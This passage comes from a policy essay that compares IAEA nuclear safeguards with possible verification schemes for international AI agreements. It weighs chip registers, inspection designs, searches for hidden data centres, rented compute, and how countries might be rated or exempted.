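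Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, by about threefold each year according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). At that rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, has stayed at 8 kg for decades. A licensing body would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same capability, and each cut would bring in more sites.

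*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more broadly that the IAEA bases its work on measurable quantities and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. This objection is strong against a scheme that rates countries by how dangerous their models are, but weaker against one that tracks hardware, because inspectors can count chips.

A national register of AI chips would be similar to a national accounting system for nuclear material. In the low-technology version Scher and Thiergart describe, countries report where their chips are and who owns them, and inspectors check a random sample at each site. An AI inspectorate could judge a register much as the IAEA judges an accounting system, by checking whether the national authority audits data centres itself and how many errors its records contain.

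*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. One AI version is a confidential hardware report that data centre operators or AI developers would send to a central body, listing chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body can compel companies to file one. National regulators could require the reports under their own laws, just as national laws require nuclear operators to keep accounts for the IAEA. Poorer countries would probably have weaker registers, so the complaint some developing states made about the IAEA's accounting factor would apply here too.

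The factor on available measures also has a workable counterpart. A data centre could keep a time-stamped log of what its chips had done, in place of a nuclear plant's mailbox declarations. Inspectors could pick entries at random and rerun the work on a computer that both sides trusted, though Scher and Thiergart warn that this computer would be difficult to build. Location checks built into chips would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and Thiergart put secure versions at least two years away when they wrote.

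IAEA inspectors can detect enrichment years later from uranium particles left on walls. This is one of the agency's most useful techniques, and it has no equivalent for AI because a cluster of chips leaves no such trace once it is removed.

### Two identical data centres

All the numbers in this example are invented. Country C and Country D each have one large data centre with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, owned by a private company that obeys the rules. Country C lets inspectors go wherever they suspect an undeclared data centre, while Country D admits them only to declared sites. A full schedule is four visits a year by two inspectors for three days each, or 24 inspection days. Searching the rest of a country takes another 8 days.

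Under the facility rule, inspectors carry out the full schedule at both sites and go nowhere else. Under country permissions, a country that accepts searches joins the upper tier, and sites in lower-tier countries may have no more than 5,000 chips. Under varied inspection, both companies keep all their chips, and inspectors halve the schedule in a country where they can search and have found nothing.

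| Design | Country C: declared site | Country C: search | Country D: declared site | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility rule | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Country permissions | 24 | 8 | 0, because the site falls below the 10,000-chip threshold | 32 |
| Varied inspection | 12 | 8 | 24 | 44 |

Country permissions therefore lead to no inspections in the country that inspectors know least about. A scheme could avoid this by inspecting smaller sites in the lower tier, but it would then no longer have a single threshold.

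Counting the chips would take little of the inspectors' time. If each server holds eight chips, the site has 2,500 servers, and a company that removed 1,000 chips would have to empty 125 of those servers. The sampling formula the IAEA uses for spent fuel implies that inspectors would need to check about 46 servers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one.

Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder. At 40% of top speed, 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 146 days. If inspectors visit every three months, at least one visit must fall during such a run. With two visits a year on known dates, the whole run can fit between them. If the two visits come at random times, the chance of at least one falling during the run is about 64%. Cutting visits from four a year to two is therefore safe only if logs or power meters cover the time between them. *Hardware-Level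 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as possible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The search in Country C matters most for undeclared chips. Suppose the full schedule has a 90% chance of detecting that a company has moved chips to a hidden site, the halved schedule has a 70% chance, and the search has a 40% chance of finding the site. If these chances are independent, the overall chances of detection are as follows.

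| How the hidden site got its chips | Facility rule, both countries | Varied inspection, Country C | Varied inspection, Country D |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the declared data centre | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| By smuggling | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Varied inspection is slightly worse than the facility rule at detecting diversion in Country C but much better at detecting smuggled chips. To match the 90% for diversion, the search would need a two-in-three chance of success. The IAEA had no measured figure of this kind when it relaxed its own inspections, and an AI inspectorate would not have one either.

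The designs also differ in how much they penalise a company for its government's policy, which it did not choose. Under varied inspection, Country D's company gets 12 more inspection days a year than its twin in Country C, but no more than it would get under the facility rule. Under country permissions, it loses the use of 15,000 chips, worth $450 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

Suppose inspectors find that another company in Country C has hidden 12,000 smuggled chips in a warehouse. The facility rule leaves the honest data centre's schedule unchanged, while varied inspection returns it to 24 days. Country permissions could move Country C to the lower tier, so the honest company would lose 15,000 chips because of what a competitor did.

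The larger penalty also gives a government more reason to accept searches. Twelve inspection days would hardly persuade Country D, and the prospect of lighter inspections has not persuaded Brazil or Argentina to accept the Additional Protocol (AP). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats this as a central weakness of the IAEA's system, because the states that cause most concern can decline its most intrusive inspections. Exporting governments partly made up for this by making an AP a condition for buying enrichment technology. Country permissions put similar pressure on governments, but they also penalize companies that have done nothing wrong.

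### Searching for undeclared data centres

The best argument for assessing countries is that someone has to look for undeclared sites. A company can open its own building to inspectors, but only a government can let them into someone else's warehouse or a military base. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, infrared images and public information to find suspect sites for inspectors to visit. It also borrows the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design, to ensure that a declared data centre has no hidden room full of chips.

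Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably find hidden data centres. They estimate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a site. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centre electricity goes to ordinary computing, so a government could hide AI chips in an existing building. They think a search might work if inspectors only needed to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

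A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of a single 100,000-chip centre. They argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Belfield's assumption that frontier training needs clusters too large to hide is less likely to hold for a government willing to pay extra.

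Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion about size in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping known sites within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the last of these to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much like other buildings.

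Scher and Thiergart report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the power needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year, so training that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need about 4 megawatts in two years. Both rates are estimates from past trends and may not last, but even at half that pace, some sites would soon use too little power for satellites to detect.

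Existing AI chips are already hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its list of large data centres covered only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. 500,000 chips would be enough to fill 100 hidden sites with 5,000 chips each.

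Both papers therefore rely more on tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, whereas many countries could mine uranium and some could enrich it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip entered a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined. This weakens the case for licensing by country, because tracking would follow each chip across borders. Tracking depends on the few countries that make chips agreeing to it, and replacing the existing stock would take years.

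Koopmanschap and Barten consider only a method's technical feasibility, leaving out law, commerce and sovereignty, which may be the greater obstacles. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control, warns first that access which shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. A government with no data centre to hide might refuse a search for that reason.

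### Companies and rented computing power

Private companies train most frontier models, and a careful company may operate under a careless government, which is an argument for licensing by facility. The argument is weaker than it looks, because private companies also run many nuclear plants, and their governments sign the safeguards agreements and make the operators keep accounts of their nuclear material.

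The better argument is that companies can rent computing power across borders. A uranium container is in one country at a time, but a developer based in Country D could rent all 20,000 chips in Country C and run its training there without moving any chips. Under a tier system, a regulator would have to decide whether to count the location of the chips, the customer's home country or both. The AI Diffusion Rule applied a similar double test to chip buyers. Counting only location would let Country D's companies escape their tier by renting abroad, while counting home country too would again penalise a company for its government's policy.

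The facility rule handles this more easily, because the operator of the data centre would check each customer's identity and report large jobs, wherever the customer came from. Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are, but only two include identity checks by companies that sell computing power, and only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

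A threshold of 10,000 chips per site, for example, would miss a customer that rented clusters of 5,000 chips at 20 sites. To detect this, regulators would have to add up the customer's use across all sites and countries, because neither a country's rating nor one data centre's records would show the total.

### Who would rate countries

Varying inspections or permissions by country requires someone to judge countries, so Russia's objection to the state-level concept would also apply to AI.

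IAEA staff make the judgement under internal review, and the Board does not vote on any country's inspection plan. According to the agency's 2014 document, auditors from outside the safeguards department also check the department's procedures from time to time.

This arrangement has been better at resisting political pressure than at preventing inconsistency. No published evidence shows that the IAEA Secretariat varied inspections to favour allies, although it publishes too little about individual countries for outsiders to check. But its teams judged similar countries by different standards, and the Secretariat did not finish a common procedure until 2024. An AI body would have the same problem with consistency and less experience to draw on. It would also have to recruit many of its experts from the few companies it inspected.

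Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, writes that an IAEA for AI would need highly international staff and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He thinks the IAEA largely meets that standard, and notes that it did not prevent the bombing of Iran. A neutral rating can inform governments, but it does not control how they respond. This matters more when a country's rating determines its permissions, because the rating then leads directly to a penalty, than when it only changes how the country is inspected.

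### What information a rating would use

The IAEA relies on its closed list of six factors and its checks on outside tips. These can expose false claims, but they cannot correct for governments that report on rivals but not on friends.

An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such tips more than the IAEA does. The IAEA gets the great majority of its information from states' own reports and from its inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest finding undisclosed data centres through human intelligence, cyber operations and analysis of power grids. Only governments with strong intelligence services can do all of these well.

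Public information could reduce this dependence. An IAEA database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country, and analysts then check the entries. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build an AI version without permission from any government or company. It would probably cover some countries better than others, because a country with a free press and companies that disclose a lot would generate more leads, and therefore more questions, than one that published almost nothing.

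### What appeal a country would have

An IAEA member has several ways to object to its treatment. The agency sends the state written statements of inspection results, discusses the relevant parts of its plan with the state, and agrees with it in advance on the level of routine inspection, which the model safeguards agreement caps. A state that is still dissatisfied can complain to the Board, as Russia did about the state-level concept as a whole.

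These protections are useful but limited. The ceilings are often far above the effort the IAEA needs, so it could inspect a state much more heavily without breaking any limit. A state cannot read its own state-level approach, so it may have to argue against a judgement without seeing the reasons. An AI scheme could set a tighter ceiling. In the example, a cap of 24 days would ensure that a bad rating never gave Country D's data centre more inspection days than the facility rule would.

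Companies cannot appeal under any IAEA procedure. Nuclear operators have to rely on their governments to object for them, which works if the government is on their side. A data centre harmed by its own government's refusal would have nobody to complain to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly criticises the IAEA because states without nuclear weapons and people who live near nuclear plants have little say over how the regime enforces its rules. An AI body could let companies challenge a rating directly, but a company would struggle to prove that its country had no hidden sites.

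### Whether the leading AI states would be exempt

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are largely exempt from safeguards, since inspectors visit only the facilities those states offer. The states made these voluntary offers in response to Japanese and European objections, but the offers did not settle the wider grievance, which Brazil raised when it ruled out an Additional Protocol.

Copying the nuclear treaty's inspection exemption for nuclear-weapon states would do more damage in AI. The treaty accepted that five states had nuclear weapons and aimed to stop others from getting them. An AI licence would mainly concern the largest training runs, and the leading developers are in the United States and China. A scheme that exempted both countries would inspect those least likely to exceed its threshold.

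Whether the leading states would accept inspection depends on the kind of agreement. Scher and Thiergart imagine a deal between the United States and China in which each wants to check the other, so neither could claim an exemption without exempting its rival too. *When the world's at stake* gives reasons to doubt that states would agree to inspection. Some nuclear arms control depends partly on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, but a state that hoped to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might see no reason for restraint.

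The leading states might instead accept inspection of commercial data centres but exclude military ones, as the United States does with the security exclusion in its AP. That would leave a large gap. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. One reactor could power tens of thousands of chips without drawing on the public grid.
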